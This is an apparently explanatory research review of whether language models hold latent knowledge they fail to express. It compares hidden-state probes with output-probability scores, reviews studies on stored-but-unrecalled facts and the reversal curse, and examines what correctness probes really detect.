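The correct answers are "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses". Plain probability ranks "Volvo" above every answer except "BMW" and puts "Volvo Buses" last. Averaging per token also puts "BMW Group" just ahead of "Volvo". P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and ties it with "BMW Group", but it ranks "Volvo" above only "BMW engines" and "Stellantis". The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, although it scores every answer below 0.5, so a cutoff at 0.5 would reject them all.

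The example shows how K works, but it is poor evidence of hidden knowledge. The question contains the word "Volvo", so a rule that favours answers repeating a word from the question would also order all eight pairs correctly. The researchers removed questions that contained the right answer, but this one stayed in because it doesn't contain the full name "Volvo Buses".

### A thousand answers to each question

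The main experiment used Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues chose these four relations because each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess. For each question, they collected the model's greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers. The dataset's answer was missing from these for 64 percent of questions, so they added it. Another language model judged which candidates were right.

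The linear probe was trained on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly. For each question, the training data included the model's right answer and a wrong one sampled at a high temperature. If the right answers had come from questions the model could answer and the wrong ones from questions it couldn't, the probe could have learned to detect which questions the model could answer, which doesn't help rank answers to the same question.

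The training and test questions had no people, products or companies in common, so the probe could not simply learn the answers. Classifiers trained only on the text of the questions and answers got about 50 percent right on new questions, no better than chance, while a classifier that used the hidden states of Qwen3-32B got 64 percent. This is good evidence that the training labels did not supply the facts.

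### The size of the gap

The probe had a higher average K than the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation. Its relative advantage averaged 40 percent overall, with 57 percent for Gemma, 48 percent for Mistral and 14 percent for Llama. In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, the advantage was 12.5 percent for Qwen3-32B.

These percentages are relative gains in K, not shares of facts that a model hides. For example, a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 is a gain of 40 percent. Random scores without ties would give an average K of 0.50.

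The choice of wrong answers also biases the comparison against the external scores. Suppose the right author is the 500th most probable of 100,000 names. Ranking by plain probability gives a K of about 0.995 if the wrong candidates are all the other names, but a K of 0 if they are only the 100 most probable names, because all of those rank above the right author. Sampling wrong answers from the model has much the same effect, because it mostly returns ones to which the model assigns high probability. The probe avoids this bias because the wrong answers were not selected for scoring high on it.

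Gekhman and colleagues sampled candidate answers from the model because most randomly chosen names would be too easy to reject. This sampling probably lowers the accuracy of P(True), the best external score in every combination, less than that of plain probability, but a model may also tend to give high P(True) scores to answers it often produces. A fairer test would add wrong answers that score highly on the probe.

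### Right answers that never appeared

For 56 percent of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. The probe still ranked the added right answer above every wrong one in some of these cases, which made up 9 percent of all questions. The figure drops to 7.2 percent if we count only cases where no right answer had appeared in any wording and the added answer had a probability below 0.01. This is about one in eight of the questions for which the model never produced a right answer.

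Luck cannot easily explain this, since a random ordering of 100 candidates would put the right answer first only 1 percent of the time. But the added answers came from a database, while the other candidates came from the model. The probe was also trained on right answers that matched the database exactly and wrong ones sampled at a high temperature, so it might rank answers partly by how clean and standard the names look. The text-only classifiers failed, which is evidence against this explanation, though their test was not limited to answers the model had never produced.

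Some of the answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples may be rare rather than practically impossible, since an answer with a probability of 0.003 has about a 5 percent chance of not appearing in that many samples.

The researchers also used the probe to choose a final answer. The figures below are averages over the three models.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sample | 22.0% |
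| Most probable sample | 22.3% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Same, with the right answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

The probe improved on greedy choice by 2.5 points, a relative gain of 12 percent, but on the most probable sample by only 1.4 points. The comparison leaves out P(True), the strongest external score, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires hidden states. Even when the candidates always included a right answer, the probe ranked a wrong one first 68 percent of the time.

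### Whether three scores can stand for all

The definition requires an internal score to beat every external one, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only three external scores. They did not try dividing an answer's probability by its probability without the question, or averaging P(True) over several wordings. The probe was also trained on thousands of labelled answers, while the external scores used no training. A classifier trained on the same labels but given only output probabilities would show how much of the gap comes from access to hidden states rather than from training.

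The researchers call their results a lower bound because a better probe might find more knowledge. This is true of internal knowledge, but the gap between internal and external knowledge could be larger or smaller than they measured, because a better external score might also find more external knowledge.

Rounding may have lowered the K of P(True). In the Volvo example, the three distinct values above 0.9 are 0.980, 0.941 and 0.926, all multiples of 1/256 to three decimals. Values between 0.5 and 1 always fit this pattern if they are stored in bfloat16, a common low-precision format, but three arbitrary values in that range would all fit it less than 2 percent of the time. Scores this coarse often tie near the top of the scale, and every tie counts as a failure. Counting the tie in the Volvo example as half a success would raise K from 0.625 to 0.69. The effect on the overall results depends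 on how common ties are.

A more basic difficulty is that a probe on the last hidden state would count as an "external" score, because it could be computed from token probabilities alone. The model computes its next-token probabilities from this state, which has about 4,000 numbers in Llama 3 8B, while the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens. Anyone with the complete list of probabilities therefore has far more equations than unknowns, and can solve for the hidden state in the rescaled form that the final step uses, then apply the probe to it.

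Gekhman and colleagues used the best layer for their probe but found that the last layers were often only slightly worse, so the gap could nearly disappear under this broad reading of "external". The experiment shows that the probe ranks answers better than the probability of the answer or of the verdict "correct" does, but not that the information is missing from the output probabilities as a whole.

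### Biases towards particular answers

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) points out that no monotonic rescaling of a score can improve its ranking, so a misplaced threshold cannot directly explain the gap.

But a bias that differs between answers can change their order. In the Volvo example, P(True) is 0.941 for "BMW" and 0.926 for "Volvo", a difference of only 0.24 in log-odds. If the model were biased towards rating famous companies as correct answers, a slightly stronger bias for BMW would be enough to put it ahead. Researchers could estimate this bias by proposing the same companies as answers to other questions, then subtract it. If this closed the gap, the cause would be a bias in the output scores, which could be corrected without using the hidden states.

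### Verifying and producing an answer

P(True) ranked answers better than plain probability in every combination. Models can therefore be better at recognising a right answer than at producing it, and anyone with access to the output probabilities can see this difference because both scores are external. Only the gap that remains after accounting for P(True) might be hidden knowledge, and for Llama that gap was small.

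*RankAlign* (2025) measures the gap between producing and verifying answers by how closely a model's scores for the two correlate over many answers. When asked whether poodles are mammals, Gemma 2 2B favours "Yes". But it gives "mammal" a relatively low probability as a continuation of "A poodle is a kind of", and the example ranks 554th among all those tested. The low probability may not reflect missing knowledge, since "dog" is a more natural way to finish the sentence.

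*UQ* (2025) found that, on harder questions, the ability to judge answers improved faster than the ability to produce them across OpenAI models from o3-mini to o3. The difference between the two abilities is therefore not limited to small models.

A model can have a high K and still answer wrongly, partly because the right answer has to outrank every wrong candidate to come first. Suppose the right answer has a 99 percent chance of beating each of 1,000 wrong candidates. K, the share of wrong candidates it beats, is then 0.99 on average, which looks like nearly perfect knowledge. But about ten wrong answers still rank above the right one on average, so the top-ranked answer would usually be wrong. If the comparisons were independent, the right answer would come first only 0.004 percent of the time, and it would need a 99.93 percent chance of beating each candidate to come first half the time.

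A model with a higher K can even give a worse final answer. Suppose one model ranks five candidates, from highest to lowest, as right, wrong, wrong, wrong, right. It ranks the right answer above the wrong one in three of the six right-wrong pairs, so K is 0.50, and its top answer is right. Another model ranks them as wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong. It orders four of the six pairs correctly, so K is 0.67, but its top answer is wrong. Cases of perfect ranking are therefore more informative about a model's ability to answer than the average K.

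### An inequality that runs one way

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a mathematical connection between producing errors and failing to recognise them. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts from the training distribution and the other half are errors chosen uniformly at random. The model's own probabilities serve as the classifier, which accepts a text if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

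err ≥ 2 × err_class − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, err_class is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures calibration at the cutoff as the difference between the share of the model's outputs that the classifier accepts and the share of training texts that it accepts. The researchers argue that δ should be small after a model's initial training on text, but later training can make it large.

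A question about someone's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the classifier gets 30 percent of the test items wrong and δ is close to zero, the model must give a wrong date at least 59.7 percent of the time.

The reverse does not follow. Suppose the model gives the right date a probability of 0.10 and one wrong date 0.90. The cutoff is 1/364, or about 0.003, so the classifier accepts both dates and rejects the other 363. It fails only when the test presents that one wrong date, which happens 0.14 percent of the time. δ is zero, because every date the model produces and every date in the training distribution has a probability above the cutoff. Yet the model answers wrongly nine times out of ten. The classifier rarely fails because the test picks wrong dates at random, so it seldom picks the one the model usually gives.

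The inequality therefore does not imply that a model that gives wrong answers has poor recognition, or that one with good recognition gives few wrong answers. It also does not cover probes, because its classifier uses the model's output probabilities. Hidden states could still separate right answers from wrong ones when that classifier fails.

### Tests from 2026

Some recent results suggest that choosing well among finished answers may require little access to hidden states. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe chose among four sampled answers to each of 39 questions. It chose correctly 34 times, compared with an expected 23 for random choice, but a selector that used only features such as the answer's length was correct 35 times. Villuri and colleagues likewise report that ten visible features of generated answers matched or beat probes on new data.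 These results weaken the general case for probes more than they weaken the 40 percent figure, because Gekhman and colleagues used short names and tested classifiers on the text alone.

Probing another model's hidden states gives a stricter comparison, because that model can read the same question and answer. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), a model's own hidden states predicted its correctness about 5 percent better than another model's did on factual questions where the models disagreed. They had no advantage in mathematics. A model's hidden states may therefore contain some private information about facts, but much of what a probe reads from them is also available from another model.

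Another control is to run the same probe on facts the model cannot know. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) used hidden states to identify which of several options a model recognised as correct. Across eight models, the method's accuracy was 70 to 87 percent, compared with 28 to 40 percent on questions the models did not know and 25 percent by chance. The scores on unknown questions show how accurate the method can be when the model does not know the answer. A similar baseline for K would use facts that became true only after the model was trained.

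*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes close to that design with OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. For the 7B model, the probe scored 80 to 83 percent on facts from the training data and 61 to 64 percent on events after the model's release. They also report that, for rare facts, the probe gave right answers an average score of 84 percent, while the model's own answers were 54 percent accurate. This supports the idea of a gap but doesn't replicate the one in K, because an average probe score and an accuracy are different measures.

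Researchers can also use training to test whether a model has an answer that it rarely gives. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with reinforcement learning that rewarded each right answer, then tested them on facts absent from that training. The models answered without written reasoning. On a set of real search questions, accuracy rose from 30 to 46 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, from 23 to 37 percent for OLMo 2 7B and from 21 to 34 percent for Qwen2.5 7B.

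The most relevant questions are those that the models never answered correctly in 128 samples before training. After training, the models answered 6 to 13 percent of them correctly. Since the reward never covered these facts, Yang and colleagues conclude that the models already had them. Some of the new correct answers could still be lucky, because training can change how a model guesses. The researchers do not estimate how often a changed guess would be right. A correct answer with a 2 percent chance of appearing in each sample would also be missing from all 128 samples about 8 percent of the time.

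Most of the improvement from reinforcement learning seems to have come from making correct answers more likely when repeated sampling could already find them. With 256 samples per question, the models did nearly as well before training as after it. Training made almost no difference on SimpleQA, a set of very hard factual questions that the models answered correctly only 4 to 5 percent of the time. The gains therefore support the view that models have more facts than their first answers show. Written reasoning may recover more facts than repeated sampling, since *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that it produces correct answers that are otherwise practically unreachable.

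## Facts that are stored but not recalled

A model can get a question wrong because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but the question doesn't elicit it. The wrong answer looks the same either way. Probes are one way to tell the two apart, but they require access to hidden states. Anyone who can send prompts can instead ask for the same fact in several settings and see whether the model ever produces it.

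### Encoding and knowing

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models this way on 2,150 facts from the openings of Wikipedia articles, which developers very probably use for training. Each fact links a subject to an object that comes later in the text. A direct question asks for the object and a reverse question asks for the subject. Each model answered every question eight times at temperature 1, and another model graded the answers. The grade for a question is

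g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

This leaves out answers that were only partly right or that the grader could not judge. The model passes if g is above 0.5.

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks that resemble the original text. In one, it continues the Wikipedia paragraph, which stops just before the fact's object. In the other, it gets the same paragraph with a direct question in place of the last sentence. A model counts as knowing a fact if it passes two wordings of the direct question and two of the reverse question, all four without the paragraph.

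The researchers tested knowledge with and without thinking, which is any text a model produces before its answer. They always tested encoding without thinking, so that a model could not work out the missing word by reasoning.

One of their examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. With invented results, a model might do this:

| Task | Correct of 8 | Correct of 8 with thinking |
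|---|---|---|
| Continue the paragraph | 7 | not tested |
| Answer a question after the paragraph | 6 | not tested |
| Where did Oasis play their first gig? (two wordings) | 8 and 7 | 8 and 8 |
| Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk? (two wordings) | 1 and 0 | 6 and 7 |

The model encodes the fact, since passing one of the first two tasks is enough to show this. Without thinking, it fails the reverse questions, so it does not know the fact. With thinking, it passes all four.

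### A quarter to a third of facts out of reach

For a given model, each fact falls into one of five profiles based on the combined test results. The table shows the percentage of facts in each.

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall (encodes, knows without thinking) | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking (encodes, knows only with thinking) | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
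| Recall failure (encodes, does not know even with thinking) | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure (neither encodes nor knows) | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding (knows only with thinking) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without thinking they fail to recall between a quarter and a third of them. With thinking, Gemini 3 Pro recalls 58 percent of the facts it had failed to recall, and GPT-5 recalls 64 percent. Across all the models trained to think before answering, this share ranges from 40 to 65 percent. Larger Gemma models encode far more facts than smaller ones, but they also have more recall failures.

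Gemini 3 Pro also encoded most rare facts but often failed to recall them directly. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. The model encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3 percent of the rare ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones. It therefore directly recalled about 60 percent of all rare facts and 84 percent of all popular ones. If it encoded rare facts as often as popular ones but recalled them no better, the 60 percent would rise only to 63. Thinking helped more with rare facts, adding 20.1 points compared with 11.3 for popular ones.

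Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes four out of four. Suppose a model passes each test 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will encode 99 percent of facts but know only 66 percent, even though no fact is harder to recall than another. A flawed question also widens the gap, because failing one question is enough for a fact not to count as known. The researchers reviewed 237 suspicious facts by hand and removed 43.

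Most of the facts that GPT-5 encodes but fails to recall under the strict definition are ones it can recall in one direction. It passes both direct questions for 82.9 percent of the facts it encodes, both reverse questions for 74 percent, and all four for about 65 percent. It therefore passes in only one direction for about 28 percent and in neither direction for about 8 percent.

The fairest comparison uses only the direct questions, because they have the same answers as the encoding tasks. GPT-5 fails at least one of two wordings of these questions for 17 percent of the facts it encodes, so the recall problem is smaller than the headline figure suggests, but still large.

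### The reversal curse

An earlier experiment found a much sharper difference between the two directions. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented celebrities and trained GPT-3 on sentences about them, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In one group of 30 facts the name always came first, and in another group of 30 the description always did. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings.

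The largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for a description 96.7 percent of the time when the description came first in training, but never when the name came first. After name-first training, it could still give the description for a name half the time under word-for-word grading, so it had learned something about these people.

The researchers then tested whether the model's output probabilities favored the right name. They gave the model a description and compared the log-probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set. In one run of the largest model, the averages were −10.47 for right names and −10.28 for random ones. None of the 12 runs, across four model sizes, showed a significant difference, and in 11 of them the right name scored slightly lower.

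The test was not very sensitive. The reported p-values imply that it could have missed a fourfold increase in the right name's probability in a single run of the largest model. But a log-probability of −10.5 is a probability of about 0.003 percent, so a fourfold increase would raise it only to about 0.01 percent.

The model had stored a fact about Daphne Barrington, but when asked about it in reverse, it ranked her name no higher than any other. Failing to rank the right answer above wrong ones on one question therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. Berglund and colleagues did not train probes, so the hidden states could still have contained a trace of the name.

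One explanation is that training on "A is B" changes how the model processes A, so that A leads to B. Training on that sentence doesn't reward the model for predicting A from B. The model can easily reverse the sentence when it is in the prompt. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes an earlier proof for a simplified one-layer model, in which the probability of predicting B from A approaches one, while the probability of predicting A from B never exceeds that of a random guess.

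Real facts often appear in both orders, which should weaken the effect but does not remove it. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time, even with ten attempts. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the effect's persistence in models trained on trillions of tokens to Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few things receive most of the mentions. A rarely mentioned fact may appear in only one order.

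### Recognition without reversal

Calderon and colleagues also found that reverse questions were harder than direct ones for 12 of their 13 models. But in multiple choice, reverse questions were easier for nine models and about as hard for the other four. They conclude that models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one.

There is another explanation, which also accounts for the null result. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained six chat models on facts about the same kind of invented celebrities and asked for the name that matched a description. Every model learned some of the facts with the name first and the others with the description first. The ranges below cover the six models. Random guessing among the four options would score 25 percent.

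| Order in training | Name, without options | Name, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

When the name came before the description in training, the models could hardly ever produce the name, but they usually picked it from a list. When the description came first, the same models usually produced the name but chose from the list about as well as chance. Since options made the models much worse on these description-first facts, the name-first results can't be explained by saying that the models had learned both directions and that options simply make recall easier.

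Both rows make sense if a model choosing among options starts from the names. It can then recall the description that goes with each name and pick the match, but only if it learned the facts name first rather than description first. When Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the fact began with a name 71 to 97 percent of the time. One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", but it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it, and chose Pendleton.

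The same could happen with the Boardwalk. A multiple-choice question that lists Oasis among four bands lets the model start from Oasis and recall the club, the direction it learned. A correct answer would show that the model has stored the fact, but not that it can recall the band from the club. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found little sign of a single record that serves both directions, even in models whose training let them answer in reverse. Their measurements suggest that such models store the two directions separately.

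This reconciles the two findings. Berglund and colleagues scored a name by the probability of producing it from the description, so the model had to predict the name's first token before any of the name was in the text. Multiple choice and P(True), in which the model judges a proposed answer, both put the name in the text first. P(True) could therefore rank the right name well even where ranking by plain probability does no better than chance. A reversed fact may show latent discrimination under one score but not the other.

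### Ruling out wrong options

A model can also recognize the right answer by elimination. One fact in the study by Calderon and colleagues is that bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money. The options for the bassist are Bobby Paterson, James Grant, Neil Cunningham and Stuart Kerr. A model that knows Grant and Kerr were in Friends Again can rule them out, which leaves two names. In the reverse question, one of the four options is Friends Again, which the wording of the question rules out.

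The researchers chose wrong options of the same type as the right one and shuffled the order so that each position was correct twice in eight attempts. A model guessing at random among four options would get at least five of the eight right only 3 percent of the time. A model guessing at random between two options would reach that score 36 percent of the time, and one that always preferred the same one would reach it half the time.

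A better baseline uses facts the model can't have stored. Ye and colleagues gave OLMo 2 models four-option questions about events after the models' release, excluding every event that any of the models could name without options. The models still chose correctly 33 to 44 percent of the time, compared with 70 to 83 percent on material from the training data.

For facts about entities that appear exactly once in the training data, the 32B model scored 68 percent. If it recognises some of these facts and chooses correctly 44 percent of the time on the rest, it recognises about 43 percent of them. If it chooses correctly only 25 percent of the time on the rest, the estimate rises to 58 percent. The 44 percent rate is uncertain because it comes from questions about recent events, which were drawn from other sources and may be harder or easier to guess. Still, elimination probably explains a good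 part, but not all, of the model's success on rare facts.

### Help from the surrounding text

The encoding tasks have a similar weakness. A paragraph of about 100 words narrows the possible answers, so a capable model might infer the missing word without having stored the fact. The information would then come partly from the prompt, just as a probe can supply information that the model lacks.

To keep the paragraphs from revealing the missing words, Calderon and colleagues had a language model select words that it rated hard to guess, and made sure that none appeared earlier in its paragraph. Three further checks kept only 36 percent of about 34,000 candidates. Even with the pass mark raised from 0.5 to 0.99, the strongest models encoded nearly all the facts. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, encoded only 14 percent of them, so the paragraphs do not simply give the answers away.

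However, a large model can infer more from a paragraph than a small one, and the study doesn't control for this. It could do so by testing models on paragraphs about events after their training. If GPT-5 completed 30 percent of those, the 95 percent figure would be much weaker evidence that it has stored the facts it fails to recall.

A stricter test gives the model only the first token of the right answer and lets it continue. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tried this with 16 models in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. On answers of two or more tokens, it corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors in English, while a random first token lowered accuracy. But the right token is also a clue, and someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris without knowing the fact.

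To separate recognition from guessing, the researchers paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two cities. For each question, they had the model continue from the first token of the correct answer and from the first token of the partner question's answer. They used only questions where the correct first token was not among the model's top candidates, and they matched the two tokens on the probability the model had assigned them. Four models continued the correct token more confidently than the wrong one in 60 to 67 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent by chance. If a model recognised some correct tokens with certainty and performed at chance on the rest, it would need to recognise 20 to 33 percent of them to reach these figures.

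The preference is good evidence that models have stored something about answers they don't produce, although the right start may also fit details of the question that matching by type doesn't account for. But the preference does little to help the model answer correctly. When Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and keep the most confident continuation, accuracy rose only slightly, because the model was usually even more confident in its own wrong start.

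### Retrieving an answer or working it out

Thinking lets a model find an answer without any hint from outside, so it is the most direct evidence that the model can use what it has stored. But the model might also work out an answer that it never stored. Calderon and colleagues consider three ways in which thinking could help a model say where Oasis first played:

1. It makes the answers more varied, so that two of eight are right where none were before.
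2. It lets the model reason that Oasis formed in Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there, and that new bands often played at it.
3. It brings up details of the band's early history that help the model retrieve the stored fact.

More varied answers cannot explain most of the gains, because two right answers out of eight give a grade of 0.25, which is still a fail. In models trained to think, thinking also made right answers more consistent. The Gemma models thought only because they were prompted to, and in most of them thinking made consistently right answers less common, as more variety would.

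Inference is harder to rule out. The researchers point out that the facts they tested need no chain of reasoning, and that thinking recovers 40 to 65 percent of the facts a model encodes but does not directly know, compared with at most 20 percent of those it does not encode. However, a model that has not stored a fact has probably stored less about the subject, so inference would fail more often on those facts too, as the researchers partly accept. The comparison also rests on few cases for the best models; Gemini 3 Pro, for example, failed to encode only about 40 facts.

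*Thinking to Recall* tests this by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent on a set of hard factual questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on simpler ones. A single copy of the phrase helped less. The filler contains no facts, so the model can't have used it as a written chain of inference, but the extra tokens let it do more computation that doesn't appear in the text.

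Adding facts from the model's own reasoning to the question helped more than adding filler of similar length, even with reasoning switched off. The researchers first removed statements that gave away the answer. In one case, the model was asked to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning it named the wrong man, and with filler it named the seventh king. Given facts about the first nine kings, it correctly named Birendra.

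The researchers call this priming, in which related facts make a stored one easier to retrieve. But the model could equally be working out the answer. If it can recite the kings in order, it only has to continue the list and need not have stored "Birendra was the tenth king". Ma and Hewitt (2026) give an example with the same ambiguity in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. They suggest that a model may recall Canberra more easily after thinking about Australia's major cities and about purpose-built capitals. Those thoughts could help the model retrieve the stored fact, but they also give it reasons to reject Sydney.

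Arbitrary facts such as dates are a better test, because they are hard to derive from other facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 2019 as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame when it answered without reasoning, and the correct year, 2018, when it reasoned first. The reasoning contained nothing useful, and replacing it with filler of the same length also produced 2018. Retrieval is a more natural explanation than derivation, but a one-year change in a single answer could also be luck.

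## What a signal of correctness tracks

A probe that separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones may not be detecting truth, because the two differ in other ways. Right answers usually come with higher confidence, are more often for easy questions, and are often better worded. A probe could use any of these differences, but each can be removed by a specific comparison.

| If the probe reads | it should fail when |
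|---|---|
| the model's uncertainty | the model is equally sure of a right answer and a wrong one |
| the question's difficulty | both answers are to the same question |
| the look of the answer | both answers have the same length, format and style |
| truth | none of these conditions should make it fail |

Even a perfect error detector identifies the right answer only when there are two possible answers. Ruling out one date for a birthday still leaves 364. Ranking many candidate answers to the same question partly solves this, because the right answer then has to score higher than the others.

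### Errors that resemble recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mostly reflect whether a model is using something it learned about the subject, rather than whether its answer is right. A model that has often seen Barack Obama's name near "Chicago" may answer that he was born there. The same association would give the right answer to a question about where he began his political career. For an obscure person, the model has no such association, so it guesses a common city, such as Portland.

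The researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. Llama answered 3,506 correctly. To sort its 8,787 errors, they used the route by which models normally recall such facts. Early layers gather information about the person at the tokens of the name, attention in the middle layers carries it to the last token, and later layers turn it into an answer. The researchers blocked attention to the name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

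JS(P, Q) = ½ × sum of P × log₂(P/M) + ½ × sum of Q × log₂(Q/M)

Here P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, M is their average, and each sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if P and Q have no token in common. Suppose "Chicago" has a probability of 0.80 and one other token has the remaining 0.20. If blocking lowers "Chicago" to 0.20, the divergence is 0.28. If blocking lowers "Chicago" only to 0.75, the divergence is 0.003, which means the answer hardly depended on the name.

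The researchers classed an error as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The researchers then tested how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUCs for Llama.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
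| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer token | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Every signal detects unassociated errors well and associated ones badly. The page views in the last row involve no measurement of the model, yet they detect unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes do. Much of what the probes detect in unassociated errors could therefore be the person's obscurity.

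A good overall AUC can hide this weakness. A score with an AUC of 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on other errors would have an overall AUC of 0.89 on Llama's natural mix, because only 16 percent of Llama's errors are associated. For the most popular people, about 29 percent of errors are associated, so the errors that users meet in practice may be harder to detect than the overall AUC suggests.

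The sorting method exaggerates the contrast somewhat. It selects errors that depend on the name even more than a typical correct answer does, so any signal that reflects this dependence will make them look like correct answers. Cheang and colleagues partly address this by directly disturbing the hidden states at the name and at the last token, which the sorting did not use. These disturbances also changed correct answers and associated errors in similar ways. The probe's score of 0.69 is still above chance, so the overlap is incomplete, though part of that score could come from recognising which type of question the model tends to get wrong.

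The researchers also trained the model to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors, while keeping its correct answers. On new questions, it refused 82 percent of those with unassociated errors. It refused questions with associated errors about as often as those it had answered correctly (28 and 29.5 percent, respectively).

When a probe detects an unassociated error, the most likely reason is that the model has stored little about the person. The detection is useful for warning a user, but it is evidence against the model having stored the right answer. Probes mostly miss the associated errors, which are better candidates for hidden knowledge because the model has learned a lot about Obama and may well have stored "Honolulu".

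Other recent work supports this conclusion. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) studied questions about scientists that models got wrong even though they could answer separate questions about the relevant facts. For Llama 3.1 8B, three detectors based on hidden states had AUCs of 0.57 to 0.66, and three based on uncertainty had AUCs of 0.53 to 0.58. A checker that could read the scientists' profiles reached 0.987. Detection may also become harder as models learn to admit when they are unsure. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) points out that the remaining errors are then mostly confident ones, which measures of uncertainty are least able to detect.

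### Hard questions and wrong answers

A probe can also predict errors by recognising hard questions. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of easy questions right and 30 percent of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of each. A score that is 1 for every easy question and 0 for every hard one has an AUC of 0.81, although it doesn't depend on the model's answer. If the model answers the same question several times, its right and wrong answers all get the same score.

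*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* separates the two kinds of prediction. The model, Ouro-RLTT, runs its 48 layers four times for each token. It wrote out its reasoning about a small logic problem, then labelled a statement in the problem as true, false or unknown. A probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of that reasoning and predicted whether the final answer would be right. The early cutoff matters because the conclusion often appears in a model's reasoning well before the line marked as the final answer, so a probe that reads up to that line may be checking an answer already written instead of predicting one.

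On the first set of questions, among responses that had not yet stated an answer, the probe had an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens written so far. But two facts about the question, the length of the required proof and the length of the prompt, gave an AUC of 0.686 by themselves.

A more careful test of difficulty used a second set of 1,164 questions. Across these questions, token probabilities and six simple facts about each question predicted errors with an AUC of 0.681, about as well as the hidden states did (0.683). Adding the hidden states to the other predictors gave 0.734, but the 95 percent interval for the gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so it is unclear whether the hidden states added anything.

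Question difficulty cannot explain why the probe scores two responses to the same question differently. In 73 pairs where the model answered the same question once correctly and once incorrectly, the probe gave the correct response the higher score 74 percent of the time. The interval, 64 to 83 percent, excludes the 50 percent expected by chance.

Even within a single question, the probe may be tracking something other than truth. In 185 of 237 such pairs, the wrong response stated its answer sooner than the right one did. The probe chose correctly in 76 percent of those pairs but in only 52 percent of the rest, so it may have detected that the model was about to answer too soon. The text seems to reveal this too, because a classifier that only counted words in the same 48 tokens chose correctly in 75 percent of the 73 pairs. On school mathematics problems, the probe chose correctly in 53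 percent of pairs, which is consistent with chance.

### What the text gives away

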